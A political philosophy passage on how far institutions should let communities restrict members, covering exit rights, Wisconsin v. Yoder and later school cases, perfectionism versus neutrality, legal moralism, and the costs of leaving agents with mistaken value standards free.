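Galston asks for more than Kukathas does. He wants the state to protect life, the normal development of children's basic capacities, and their ability to take part in the wider society. Communities may otherwise follow their own ways, provided that members have a meaningful right of exit. Galston thinks this right is meaningful only if members know about other ways of life, can assess them, have not been brainwashed, and could manage outside the community. The elders' ban on library books might keep Ruth from knowing what else she could do, and if she has learned no trade but tending the shrine, she could not support herself elsewhere.

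Crowder thinks these conditions commit Galston to more than toleration. Someone who knows about other ways of life, can assess them and has not been brainwashed has much of what philosophers mean by autonomy. To meet the conditions, an institution would have to educate children for autonomy, even if it called the policy something else. Crowder welcomes this result because he thinks pluralists should help people revise their ends when values conflict.

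The two also disagree about which diversity matters. Crowder (2006) explains in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* that community is a real good and a source of people's values, but that values also conflict within cultures, for example when public duty clashes with family loyalty. Crowder therefore wants people to have a range of values within their own community. If each community in the valley kept its members from exploring, each inhabitant would have only one way of life, even though a visitor would find three.

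Galston can answer that his conditions require less than Crowder's ideal. A school can tell Ruth what the scholars do and teach her enough to join them without encouraging her to doubt her religion. Galston and Crowder would then still disagree about the curriculum, in particular whether a school must teach children to question their parents' beliefs. Weinstock suggests that each kind of liberal has to make concessions that might remove the distinction between them.

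### The price of leaving

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn early to defer to others. A woman with three children and no money of her own may be unable to leave even if she has a legal right to. Okin added that people who can easily leave have more influence while they stay, because others have to take their complaints seriously. A community that only men can leave will therefore tend to have rules that suit men.

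Okin also doubted that exit would be an adequate remedy even if it were easy. A woman may love her religion and her family and object only to the rule that bars her from inheriting. With only a right of exit, she must choose between unfair treatment and losing nearly everyone she knows. Some communitarian philosophers would say that by leaving she also loses part of herself. Crowder describes Michael Sandel's view that people are partly constituted by the values of the communities that formed them.

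The British political theorist Brian Barry did not think the state should remove every cost of leaving. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he separated the costs by their source:

- Intrinsic costs are part of what leaving means. If Ruth leaves the order, she can no longer share in its prayers as a member.
- Associative costs come from what other people are entitled to do. Her cousins may stop visiting her, and the council cannot order them to be friendly.
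- External costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose. If the mill owner belongs to the order and dismisses Ruth from her job for leaving, the council should protect her.

Property is harder to classify. Hutterites, who are Anabaptist Christians like the Amish, own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men whose Manitoba colony had expelled them after they joined another church claimed a share of the assets they had helped build. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they were entitled to nothing. A follower of Kukathas can say that the men had accepted common ownership and remained free to leave. Okin's argument suggests that someone who would leave with no savings after decades of work has a formal right to exit but little practical ability to use it.

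They are using different senses of freedom. If the council secures only negative freedom, it has to unlock the gates, and perhaps deal with elders who threaten or chase people who leave. If it secures the real ability to act, it also has to provide schooling, some money and a place to stay. It would probably tax the communities to pay for these, so the order would help to fund its own members' leaving.

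### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes an ideal in which people rely almost entirely on their freedom to leave for protection. He asks readers to imagine creating any world they like, with any inhabitants, each of whom can leave and create another world on the same terms. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine a lasting alternative they would prefer. If its creator exploits the others, they will leave and set up the same world without him.

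The nearest real equivalent is what Nozick calls a framework for utopia, a society in which anyone may try to found a community, join one that will admit them, or leave. He thinks no single community could be best for everyone because people differ so much. Although the framework is libertarian, Nozick allows communities within it to be as strict as their members will accept.

In the imagined worlds, people lose nothing by moving. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that moving involves some loss, and that Ruth, now an adult, would rate life among the scholars at 10 by her own standard. She will stay in the order if she rates her life there at least 10 minus what she would lose by moving.

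| Cost of moving | Least the order must offer to keep her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 |

If moving is easy, the order has to treat her almost as well as the scholars would, but if moving is hard, it can keep her while offering very little. It can also keep her by making sure she hears only bad things about the scholars' life, so that she rates it at 3. So competition between communities protects members only if they can move easily and have accurate information.

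Nozick noted that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and that some authority will have to enforce the right to leave. His framework therefore needs an institution above the communities, with enough power to enter a monastery and ask whether anyone wants to go. Nozick saw that some people who leave owe their community money. A religious order that paid to train a doctor who promised to stay may be entitled to repayment, but a large enough debt would keep the doctor from leaving. Nozick also thought a free system would let an adult sell himself into slavery, which means a person could permanently give up the right to leave.

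Children were the hardest case. Nozick wrote that somebody must somehow ensure that they learn about the range of alternatives, though their home community may think it vital that they do not. He did not say who should teach them or how much.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The leading American case on how far a community may restrict its members' freedom is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers, including Jonas Yoder, took their children out after the eighth grade, when the children were 14 or 15. A county court fined each father $5.

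The Amish accepted elementary school because children need to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it rewards competition and worldly success, and because it takes children away from the community during the years they learn its work and prepare for adult baptism. Before the trial, their lawyer proposed a compromise modelled on Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent refused. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community in the United States.

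The dispute was therefore about one or two years of school, and the Court ruled for the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that only interests "of the highest order" can outweigh a legitimate claim to the free exercise of religion. He accepted that education prepares citizens to vote and support themselves, but found that the extra schooling would add little to what the Amish already taught their children. He noted that none of the Amish in the county was unemployed or known to have received public assistance. Six of the seven justices who took part joined his opinion in full.

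Wisconsin had also argued that some children would leave the Amish and would need the schooling. Burger called this highly speculative and said there was no specific evidence that the community was losing members. But in separate opinions in the case, Justice Byron White quoted testimony by Hostetler that the Amish had lost many members even as their total number grew, and Justice William Douglas cited Hostetler's finding that 30% had left one Pennsylvania church, along with reports of up to 50% elsewhere. At the Pennsylvania rate, about 77 of the roughly 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin in 1968 would eventually leave.

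These figures can support either side. Kukathas could say that if 30% of people leave with an eighth-grade education, the right to exit is one that people can use in practice. Okin could ask how many of those who left were women, how they fared, and how many others wanted to leave. White thought the case was close. He wrote that some Amish children may want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state may legitimately try to keep such options open. He joined the majority because the children already had eight years of school and Wisconsin had not shown that those who left the community would be unable to study later. He said it would have been "a very different case" if the parents had refused all schooling.

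Burger's opinion partly assumes what it needs to show. He judged the value of two more years of school by whether they prepare a child for life in a separate farming community, but the state was worried about children who would leave that community. His argument that two years of compulsory high school would strongly influence a child's religious future is stronger. Ruth's upbringing will shape her whether the elders or the council controls it, so the council can't stay neutral by leaving the decision to her parents.

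In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the children whether they wanted to attend high school. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, so he agreed with the ruling in her father's case. He wanted new hearings for the other two, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller. He wrote that if a child wants to attend high school and is mature enough to have a view, the state may well be able to override the parents. The majority answered that Wisconsin was prosecuting the parents, that the children were not parties to the case, and that nothing suggested the children disagreed with their parents. It did not decide what should happen if they did.

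A hearing would help a child who already wants to go to school, but not one who has never heard of anything that would make her want to. It would also be hard on a child like Vernon, who would have to tell a judge, and therefore his parents, that he rejected their wishes.

The ruling protects only religious standards, so the council could not simply copy it. Burger said that if the Amish had rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did when he withdrew to Walden Pond, they would have had no claim. He also relied on their three centuries of history and said few other groups could make such a case. Under the maximal freedom policy, a commune of philosophers founded last year would have the same claim as the Amish.

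### From high school to storybooks and vaccines

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the parents' right to cover children who stay in public school. In the 2022–23 school year, Montgomery County in Maryland introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender themes for pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade. The school board at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped, partly because so many had asked. Parents of several religions sued.

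The Court ruled for them by six votes to three. It held that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it requires their children to attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to pass on. It took this test from *Yoder* and rejected the lower courts' view that *Yoder* applied only to its own unusual facts. A policy that imposes such a burden must serve an interest of the highest order and be narrowly tailored to it. The board already excused pupils for other reasons, which weakened its claim that it could not do so here. The Court granted a preliminary injunction that requires the board, until the appeals are over, to notify these parents about lessons that use the books and let them withdraw their children.

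The parents in *Mahmoud* did not belong to a single community with its own farms and rules, so the right belongs to parents as individuals and does not depend on a community being at risk of disappearing. The children were also much younger than Frieda Yoder, so asking for their views would settle less. Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026) presents an article by the law professor L. Joe Dunman, who notes that the Court based the right on a small set of its own decisions, not on the text or history of the First Amendment.

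An Amish case soon tested whether the principle extends to school vaccination. New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools and parents lost in the lower courts. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and ordered the case reconsidered in light of *Mahmoud*. According to the essay *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before set aside a judgment that upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

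The Amish lost again in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. They argued that their burden was greater than the one in *Mahmoud*, because parents can answer an unwelcome lesson at home but cannot reverse a vaccination. The judges replied that the burden was of a different kind, because the law sets a health condition for attending school in person, in order to protect other people. It does not control what children learn or put school officials in the parents' place as religious teachers. Another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion about West Virginia's law earlier in 2026.

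The Supreme Court has since turned down two parents who wanted religious exemptions from school vaccination. In September 2026 it refused a New York parent an injunction for the duration of an appeal, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26A239* (2026). On 3 December it denied a similar request from a father in Maine, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have ruled for the parent both times.

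The vaccination rulings are easier to defend under the maximal freedom policy than *Yoder* is. An unvaccinated pupil can infect a child from another family, so the council can protect someone outside the community by restricting the parents' freedom. In *Yoder*, the freedom at stake was that of the parents' own child. The Second Circuit also describes *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), in which the Supreme Court restored an injunction against policies that allegedly stopped schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition at school unless the child consented. There the child's wishes could conflict directly with the parents' claims, the situation that worried Douglas.

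### Does a culture have a right to continue?

In *Yoder*, the Court gave the survival of the Amish as one of its reasons. Burger wrote that the danger to an ancient faith mattered even if its followers could move to a more tolerant state. An agent's right against destruction does not cover this case, because a culture can end without anyone dying if its young people take up other ways of life.

Charles Taylor defended policies that aim at cultural survival in his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*. His example was Quebec, which barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to publicly funded English-language schools. He observed that such laws serve people who already value French and are also meant to ensure that there will be French speakers in the future. Taylor thought a liberal society could pursue this goal if it respected fundamental rights, such as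 freedom of religion and speech. He did not count the choice of a school's language as one of these rights.

The Israeli philosophers Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal based the claim on the rights of individuals. In *Liberalism and the Right to Culture* (1994), they argued that people have a right to their own culture, not just to some culture, because their own culture gives them their identity. The state may therefore have to support a minority's way of life as well as leave it alone. They applied this to Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose culture does not encourage its members to choose between ways of life.

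The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that we cannot conserve cultures as we conserve species, because a tradition, unlike a species, continues only if the people who grow up in it find it worth continuing. The state can give them the chance to adopt the tradition. But if the state guarantees that they will, it takes away their freedom to refuse, and without that freedom they cannot agree to it.

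Taylor has a good reply when people's separate choices defeat a goal they share. Suppose 30 families all want a village school to continue in their own language. A family that switches to the school in town gains 2 from better job prospects, but all 30 families, including that one, lose 0.1 because the village school gets weaker. Each family therefore gains 1.9 by switching, whatever the others do. But if all of them switch, each ends up with 2 − 30 × 0.1 = −1, worse than if they had all stayed. The families could reasonably agree to a rule that keeps everyone in the village school.

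That agreement binds the people who made it but not their children, who may not care whether the language survives. Yet the children are the people a policy of survival most needs to keep. Margalit and Halbertal's argument has a similar limit. Ruth's parents have a strong interest in keeping the culture that formed them, but this doesn't give them a claim that it should form her as well. If she leaves as an adult, she has shown that her identity doesn't depend on it as theirs does.

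White's footnote in *Yoder* also suggests that a culture may survive without keeping every member, since the Amish grew over 50 years while losing many of theirs. Hostetler's prediction about high school may still have been right, because adolescence could matter more to the Amish than any later choice. If so, the council would have to decide whether to let a culture disappear because its young people did not want it once they had seen something else.

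### Groups or individuals?

The maximal freedom policy cannot treat the order and Ruth as two agents with equal claims. The order acts only through its members, and mostly through its elders. If the council counted the order's freedom in addition to its members' freedom, it would count the elders' wishes twice and Ruth's hardly at all. Kukathas avoids this mistake because he, too, derives a community's authority from its individual members. But he wrongly treats a child's presence in the community as a member's consent.

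If individual freedom is what counts, groups keep most of their independence. Adults who want a life of silence and obedience can have one, because they are free to live under strict rules. The elders may ban library books for everyone who has agreed to the ban and remains free to leave, but they may not extend it to Ruth in a way that stops her from ever leaving. Their freedom to develop value by their own standard would then be used to prevent her from developing a standard of her own.

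Under this answer, the council must still decide how much schooling gives children a real chance to leave, and the elders will say that its estimate reflects the scholars' standard. Maximising freedom is also difficult because every upbringing closes off some options. A child who practises the cello for four hours a day will probably never be a gymnast. A council that tried to maximise each child's future options would have to supervise every family in the valley, including those of the pleasure group and the scholars. Galston's minimum conditions are more workable because they require only enough knowledge and skill to leave, but a council that adopts them gives up maximising individual freedom.

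## Should institutions promote better ways of life if they can identify them?

Suppose a hall of dice machines opens in the valley, and several villagers start to spend twelve hours a day there. They play for tiny stakes, harm nobody else and want to carry on. The council correctly believes that this is a poor way to spend a life, but the maximal freedom policy forbids it to act on that belief. Perfectionists think that the council may act, and that the policy requires it to withhold help from people who would benefit.

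### The case for helping

Perfectionists hold that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes the move from this view to politics as a natural one. In outline:

1. Some ways of life are better than others, whatever the people living them believe.
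2. Institutions can sometimes help people to lead the better ones.
3. Anyone who can help others to live better has a reason to do so.
4. Institutions therefore have a reason to promote better ways of life, and anyone who wants them to refrain must show what outweighs it.

Most people reason like this in private life. If a friend watched someone waste ten years on dice and said nothing out of respect for that person's standard of value, we would probably think the friend didn't care. The best-known critics of perfectionism often grant the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument. They argue that a state acting on true beliefs about the good would still act illegitimately.

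Value pluralism does not help these critics much. A perfectionist can accept that nobody can rank the monk's life against the scholar's and still hold that both are better than a life spent playing dice. The philosopher Steven Wall has proposed a restricted principle of neutrality. If several ideals of the good have followers in a society and reason cannot rank them, the state should be neutral in its support of them. A council that adopted this principle could fund the observatory and the monastery even-handedly and give the dice hall nothing.

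The liberal presumption that interference needs a justification is a bigger obstacle, but it mainly concerns coercion, and the council can use gentler means, such as arguing with the players, teaching their children some astronomy, or paying for free evenings at the observatory. The players can ignore all of this, though their taxes will cover part of the cost. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* accepts that moderate perfectionism relies on this indirect coercion and argues that it is morally justifiable.

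Rewards can also interfere with people's judgement. In 1873 The Spectator, a British weekly, argued that a sudden and violent hope can prevent a deliberate choice as completely as a sudden fear can, while a faint fear that someone has long considered interferes much less. If that is right, offering a poor dice player a fortune to take up astronomy could leave him less free than fining him a penny a day.

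### Raz on worthless options

Joseph Raz combined perfectionism with a strong concern for freedom. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that autonomy is part of a good life and requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, explains that Raz distinguished the capacity for autonomy from success in exercising it, and quotes his view that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". So if the council closed the dice hall and the players still had plenty of good things to do, they would have fewer options but lose nothing that made their autonomy valuable.

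Raz limited the means the council may use. A prison sentence stops someone from doing nearly everything, good or bad, so it damages the autonomy that institutions are supposed to protect. So he accepted a version of the harm principle, but unlike Mill he included harm to oneself. The council might tax the dice hall heavily, but it could not jail the players merely because dice is worthless. It might still restrain a player who was ruining his own life, so Raz's limit protects the players less than Mill's does.

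*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz went too far in saying that autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue the good and that bad options do not matter to it. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects. For example, a satirist may have a real talent only for a kind of comedy that is often cruel. If a council banned cruelty on stage, she might have no work that suited her.

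Raz can still explain why the freedom to worship matters more than the freedom to torment animals, but, like Charles Taylor, he has to judge what each freedom is worth.

### Must the state be neutral?

Defenders of neutrality disagree about what it forbids. Some say the state may not promote any good without its subjects' consent, others that it may not aim at goods that lack a social consensus, and others that it may not justify its actions by appealing to disputed views of the good. The last rule would still allow a council to fund the order's chapel on the ground that a common religion keeps the peace, because peace is a neutral goal. Some neutralists forbid this too, because the council would be favouring one community to achieve that goal.

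The usual defence of neutrality appeals to respect for persons. The American philosopher Charles Larmore argues that people can think and act for reasons, and that we respect this capacity only if we insist on political principles that are as justifiable to them as to us. Wall replies that respecting someone's capacity to reason is different from respecting the beliefs they reach. If the council tells the dice players honestly why it is paying for telescopes, it treats them as people who can follow an argument and change their minds.

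Martha Nussbaum answers that a government that denigrates a doctrine also marks its followers as less worthy, because people's doctrines are so closely tied to their search for meaning. This argument is persuasive when applied to the monks, but less so when applied to people who play dice to pass the time.

Neutralists also have to decide which beliefs deserve this respect. If a belief must survive new information and critical reflection, many common outlooks will fail, and the state may disfavour them. If a belief only has to result from a search for meaning, the state must be neutral about nearly everything, including outlooks that nobody reached by reasoning, and it is hard to claim that such neutrality follows from respect for people's power to reason. Wall's argument seems to succeed against neutrality as a general rule, though it leaves open whether neutrality could have another basis,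 such as the need for people to cooperate.

The philosopher George Sher denies that cooperation requires governments to be neutral between ways of life. He also points out that governments shape what people want whether they mean to or not. If a council builds a road past the public baths, more people will bathe. Sher concludes that producing such effects on purpose does not by itself reduce autonomy any further. Doing nothing also has effects, since the owner of a dice hall will advertise even if the council doesn't promote the baths.

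### Does a subsidy insult anyone?

Sher's argument concerns effects, but some critics object to the intention. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks a government that changes the incentives attached to people's options treats them as unable to decide on the merits. Jonathan Quong argues that even a subsidy is paternalist if its purpose is to steer people towards better pursuits, because it rests on the presumption that they cannot be trusted to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. This fails to respect their equal status, even if nobody forces them to do anything. *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview published by Marshall, presents the alternative as a fair framework within which each person can pursue their own plan of life.

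Perfectionists reply that everyone makes mistakes, and that allowing for them is not an insult. The state already presumes that some citizens are mistaken when it enforces a disputed view of justice, a point that also underlies the asymmetry objection. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, adds that if paternalism is always a wrong to some degree and we have a duty to reduce wrongs, Quong's account makes impossible demands on us.

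Many subsidies do not involve a low opinion of anyone. The council might pay for the observatory because discoveries are worth making, even if no villager's life improves. It would not be treating the dice players like children, though they could still complain about the tax. People can also approve of public support for things they never use. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, describes someone who wants the state to conserve historic buildings but does not intend to visit them. Sládeček thinks that a town may build a running track without insulting those who prefer television, and that coin collectors cannot demand equal support for their hobby.

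Quong's charge applies to a narrower class of policies. If the council paid only the dice players to attend lectures on wasting time, the players would have good reason to feel insulted.

According to *How Liberal is Liberal Equality?* (1995), Dworkin defended "indiscriminate subsidies" that preserve a rich and varied background for art without favouring particular content. In the valley, the council might build a hall that anyone could book for a concert, a lecture or a prayer meeting. This would reduce the risk of favouritism, but the council would still be judging that a rich culture is better than a poor one.

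### Enforcing a shared morality

Legal moralists go further than Raz and Wall and hold that the law may punish conduct because it is immoral. Stephen, an English lawyer and later a judge, gave the classic reply to Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He held that the state cannot be neutral and has a duty to adopt a moral code. He also believed that social order depends on force, which gives morality, law and religion their power to restrain people. Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* traces this belief to Thomas Hobbes.

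Stephen replaced the question of whether an action harms others with three others: whether the aim of compulsion was good, whether compulsion would achieve it, and whether the drawbacks were too great. These sensible questions expose a weakness in Mill, who ruled out one kind of compulsion before looking at its results. But the answers often favour leaving people alone. Stephen thought that using the law to regulate love and friendship was like using tongs to remove an eyelash from someone's eye.

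Patrick Devlin, an English High Court judge, renewed the argument in 1959. A government committee had recommended two years earlier that the law should stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* quotes its view that there must remain "a realm of private morality and immorality" outside the law's business. Devlin disagreed:

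1. Shared moral ideas help to hold a society together.
2. If people abandon too many of these ideas, the society will disintegrate.
3. A society may use the law against whatever threatens its existence.
4. The law may therefore punish immorality, even in private.

This argument does not require the shared morality to be true. A council persuaded by Devlin could enforce whatever most of the valley believed.

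H. L. A. Hart separated two claims in Devlin's work, which The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* calls the "disintegration thesis" and the "conservative thesis". Hart found no evidence for the first. If Devlin meant that private sexual behaviour causes societies to collapse, he needed historical examples. If he instead meant that a society is its morality, then every change in moral attitudes ends one society and begins another, and there is no reason to fear such an ending. The conservative thesis is that a majority may preserve its morality by law because people value it. Hart objected that this would protect any established morality, however cruel.

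Later events favour Hart, since society in England and Wales did not disintegrate after Parliament changed the law there in 1967. Devlin was right, and Hart agreed, that people who live together need some common moral rules, such as rules against violence. But the three communities in the valley can share those rules without sharing a value standard.

The debate between Hart and Devlin is less settled than it once seemed. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, recalls that in the mid-1960s criminal law theorists generally thought Hart had won. In a 2013 journal issue on the debate, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument.

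Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, defends a current version called common good constitutionalism. In *Beyond Originalism*, Vermeule (2020) proposes that American officials read the Constitution in light of moral principles that serve the common good. These include respect for authority and hierarchy, solidarity within families and unions, and a willingness to "legislate morality". He expects court rulings that protect free speech, abortion and sexual liberties to become vulnerable, and he wants the state to protect people from pandemics, exploitative employers and environmental destruction. Unlike Devlin's, his argument depends on the morality being correct.

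Some of Vermeule's critics share his belief in natural law. The Federalist Society's *Against Living Common Goodism* argues that the Constitution gives judges no power to read natural-law principles into it, and that judges who take over a legislature's authority violate the rule of law even when their cause is good. Most perfectionists are also more modest than Vermeule about what the state should promote. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022) notes that they generally do not want it to pursue any religious doctrine.

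### The endorsement constraint

Another objection is that promoting good lives against people's wishes cannot work. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people's lives improve only when they live by their own beliefs about what is valuable. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint, and Dworkin defended a similar idea. Prayer is the most convincing example, because the council would hardly bring the bathers closer to God by forcing them to attend chapel every morning.

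Thomas Hurka distinguishes two versions of the view that how much an activity improves a person's life depends on whether they value it. On the strong version, an activity adds nothing to the life of someone who does not value it. On the weak version, it adds something, but would add more if they valued it. Sládeček supports Hurka's criticism of the strong version with the example of Franz Kafka, who was dissatisfied with works that turned out to be masterpieces. But Kymlicka can reply that his claim is about whether writing them made Kafka's life better for Kafka, not whether the books are good.

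Suppose a year of dice is worth 4 to a villager who loves it, and a year of astronomy would be worth 12 to her if she valued it. Because she doesn't, astronomy might be worth 6 to her on the weak version, and is worth 0 on the strong version. The council would therefore improve her life by forcing her to spend the year on astronomy if the weak version is true, but would make it worse if the strong version is.

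Neither version rules out closing the dice hall. If the villager then took up chess, which she also likes and which is worth 8 to her, she would be doing something better that she endorses. Dworkin objected that living well means responding to the challenge of one's circumstances, and that others cannot improve this challenge when they have "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" it in advance. But custom, prices and other people's choices have already narrowed what anyone in the valley can do, so Dworkin needs to explain why narrowing by the council is worse. He relied on a right to ethical independence, under which the choices of many individuals should create people's surroundings.

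### Coming to value what one was forced to do

People sometimes come to endorse what others first made them do. Many adults, for example, are glad that someone made them learn to read music. Suppose the council makes the villager study astronomy for two years, then lets her choose for the next eight. The table uses the strong version of the endorsement constraint, so the forced years are worth nothing.

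| | First two years | Next eight years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council leaves her alone | 2 × 4 | 8 × 4 | 40 |
| It forces her, and she comes to love astronomy | 0 | 8 × 12 | 96 |
| It forces her, and she goes back to dice | 0 | 8 × 4 | 32 |

If *p* is the chance that she comes to love astronomy, the expected value of forcing her is 96*p* + 32(1 − *p*). This exceeds 40 when *p* is greater than 0.125, so above that threshold even the strong constraint favours compulsion. Richard Arneson makes this kind of objection to Dworkin. Vermeule expects subjects to "come to thank the ruler" once the law has given them better habits and desires.

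Dworkin accepted that a person can benefit from coercion they later endorse, but not if the coercion has reduced their ability to judge the change critically. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls his limits on endorsement arbitrary, and points out that people hold many convictions without much reflection and that the law inevitably helps to shape them. Both points are true, but without some such limit the council could satisfy the endorsement constraint by brainwashing people into any life. A villager who has tried both dice and astronomy and is free to return to the dice hall can judge better than one who can no longer imagine returning.

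Later gratitude is also poor evidence that the new life is better. If the order trained the bathers to pray, many would eventually thank the monks, but the pleasure group might receive just as many thanks for training the monks to bathe. A ruler who relies on habituation therefore needs some other reason to think the imposed life is good.

It is also unclear when endorsement has to occur. A monk might value his vows for forty years and reject them on the day he dies. If only his final view counts, that rejection outweighs forty years of endorsement. If each year is judged by his view at the time, as in the table, the constraint permits compulsion whenever the later gains are large enough. Either way, the constraint works better as a warning that coercion often fails than as a ban on coercion.

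It also matters who does the coercing, because people let their families interfere in ways they do not let the state. Hurka imagines a weak-willed philosopher whose wife makes him read philosophy when he would rather watch television. Sládeček replies that the man might accept this from his wife but would object if the police came to turn off the television.

### Can officials be trusted to choose?

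So far we have assumed that the council is right about what is good. But real officials can be mistaken, and people with something to gain can influence them. The scholars might fill the council and conclude that scholarship is the best life. The owner of the dice hall might persuade the council that playing dice trains the mind.

Hurka suggests that a state could do some good with little coercion by forbidding only the worst of ten activities. To illustrate how people distinguish an evil activity from one that merely has less value, he mentions those who want to ban homosexuality. Sládeček finds the example perplexing because such a ban depends on one group's religious or other convictions. The example also shows how officials might use the power Hurka describes, since the British officials who prosecuted gay men were confident that they were suppressing something evil.

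Perfectionists answer that officials who cannot recognise a good life may be no better at recognising justice, and that legal rights can restrain them in both cases. But the valley needs courts, and it can manage without an official ranking of pastimes. Coercion also does more damage when the council is wrong, since mistakenly banning prayer ruins the monks' lives, while mistakenly subsidising dice only wastes some money. The unreliability of officials is therefore a strong argument against coercion and a much weaker one against subsidies that a later council can cancel.

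### Is maximal freedom a single standard too?

Vermeule thinks neutrality is an illusion, because decisions that exclude morality as a ground for public action rest on a particular account of morality. If he is right, the maximal freedom policy also imposes one standard on everyone, which ranks freedom highest.

Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl accept that politics rests on a theory of the good and try to derive liberty from it. In *Norms of Liberty* (2005), they argue that human flourishing is objective but takes a different form in each person, and that self-direction is the one thing every form requires. They conclude that the law should protect self-direction for everyone and leave the rest to individuals. They regard rights as rules that let people pursue good lives side by side, not as instructions for living well.

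This explains how a single standard for institutions can allow many ways of life. Most of the monks could accept that standard, because they chose obedience for themselves. But someone who believes that even forced worship can save a soul would reject the claim about self-direction, and the council would overrule him. It would also overrule anyone who thought that much more knowledge was worth a little less freedom.

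The charge is therefore correct, and defenders of the policy should stop claiming that institutions impose no standard of their own. They can still say that their standard leaves more room for others. The monks can pray in a valley where the council puts freedom first, but the bathers could not bathe if it enforced the monks' rule. This is a good reason to prefer the policy to enforced piety, but a poor reason to forbid a small tax for an observatory, since the bathers could still bathe and the monks could still pray.

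Perfectionists are right, then, that institutions have a reason to help people live well, and that this reason can justify persuasion, schooling and modest subsidies. It may sometimes justify making a worthless option more expensive. None of this requires a single standard of value for everyone. Raz and Wall both think there are many good ways to live, so they have no reason to make the scholars live like monks. Devlin's argument supports only the moral rules that a society needs to survive, and Vermeule's depends on trusting officials more than they have usually earned. Someone who believed in a single basic value and wanted to maximize it would have a further reason to impose it.

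## How much is lost if agents with a mistaken standard are left free?

Classical utilitarians hold that only well-being is valuable in itself and that more of it is always better. Suppose they are right, and the pleasure group knows how to turn land into well-being. If the council gives each community 30 of the valley's 90 units of land, the valley could lose up to two thirds of the possible well-being. The actual loss would be smaller, because monks and scholars enjoy their lives too. If their land yields a quarter as much well-being per unit as the orchards do, the valley produces 30 + 60 × 0.25 = 45 units of well-being, half of the possible 90.

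A council that accepted this argument might also have to take the pleasure group's land. Shulman and Bostrom expect that mass-produced digital minds could draw vast benefits from resources, which would give them stronger claims than any human has. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, reproduced by Stafforini, an AI system making hedonium leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. If the land were used for hedonium, the bathers would lose their music, their friendships and probably their lives.

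Bostrom was reluctant to accept that sacrifice even if hedonism is true. He suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and turning the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium, which would achieve nearly all the possible good. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the choice to preserve the Milky Way affects only that galaxy, so what happens in the others is irrelevant to judging it. By his illustrative figures, the Milky Way would have 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ happier ones. He compares Bostrom's defence to excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He admits he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that anyone who holds it gives morality great weight.

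### Proportional and levelling standards

Häggström's objection assumes that a galaxy of pleasure is worth as much when there are already a hundred billion others as when there are none. This holds under a proportional standard, where twice as much land, equally well used, always achieves twice as much. But some standards are levelling, which means that extra land achieves less and less. The monks, for example, may need enough woodland to be out of earshot of the baths, and have little use for more.

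Suppose *r* units of land have a value of *r*/90 by a proportional standard and 1 − *e*^(−*r*/10) by a levelling one. The table shows each value as a share of the value of all 90 units by the same standard.

| Land | Proportional standard | Levelling standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 63% |
| 30 | 33% | 95% |
| 60 | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 90 | 100% | 100% |

An equal split therefore costs 67% of the possible value by the proportional standard, but only 5% by the levelling one.

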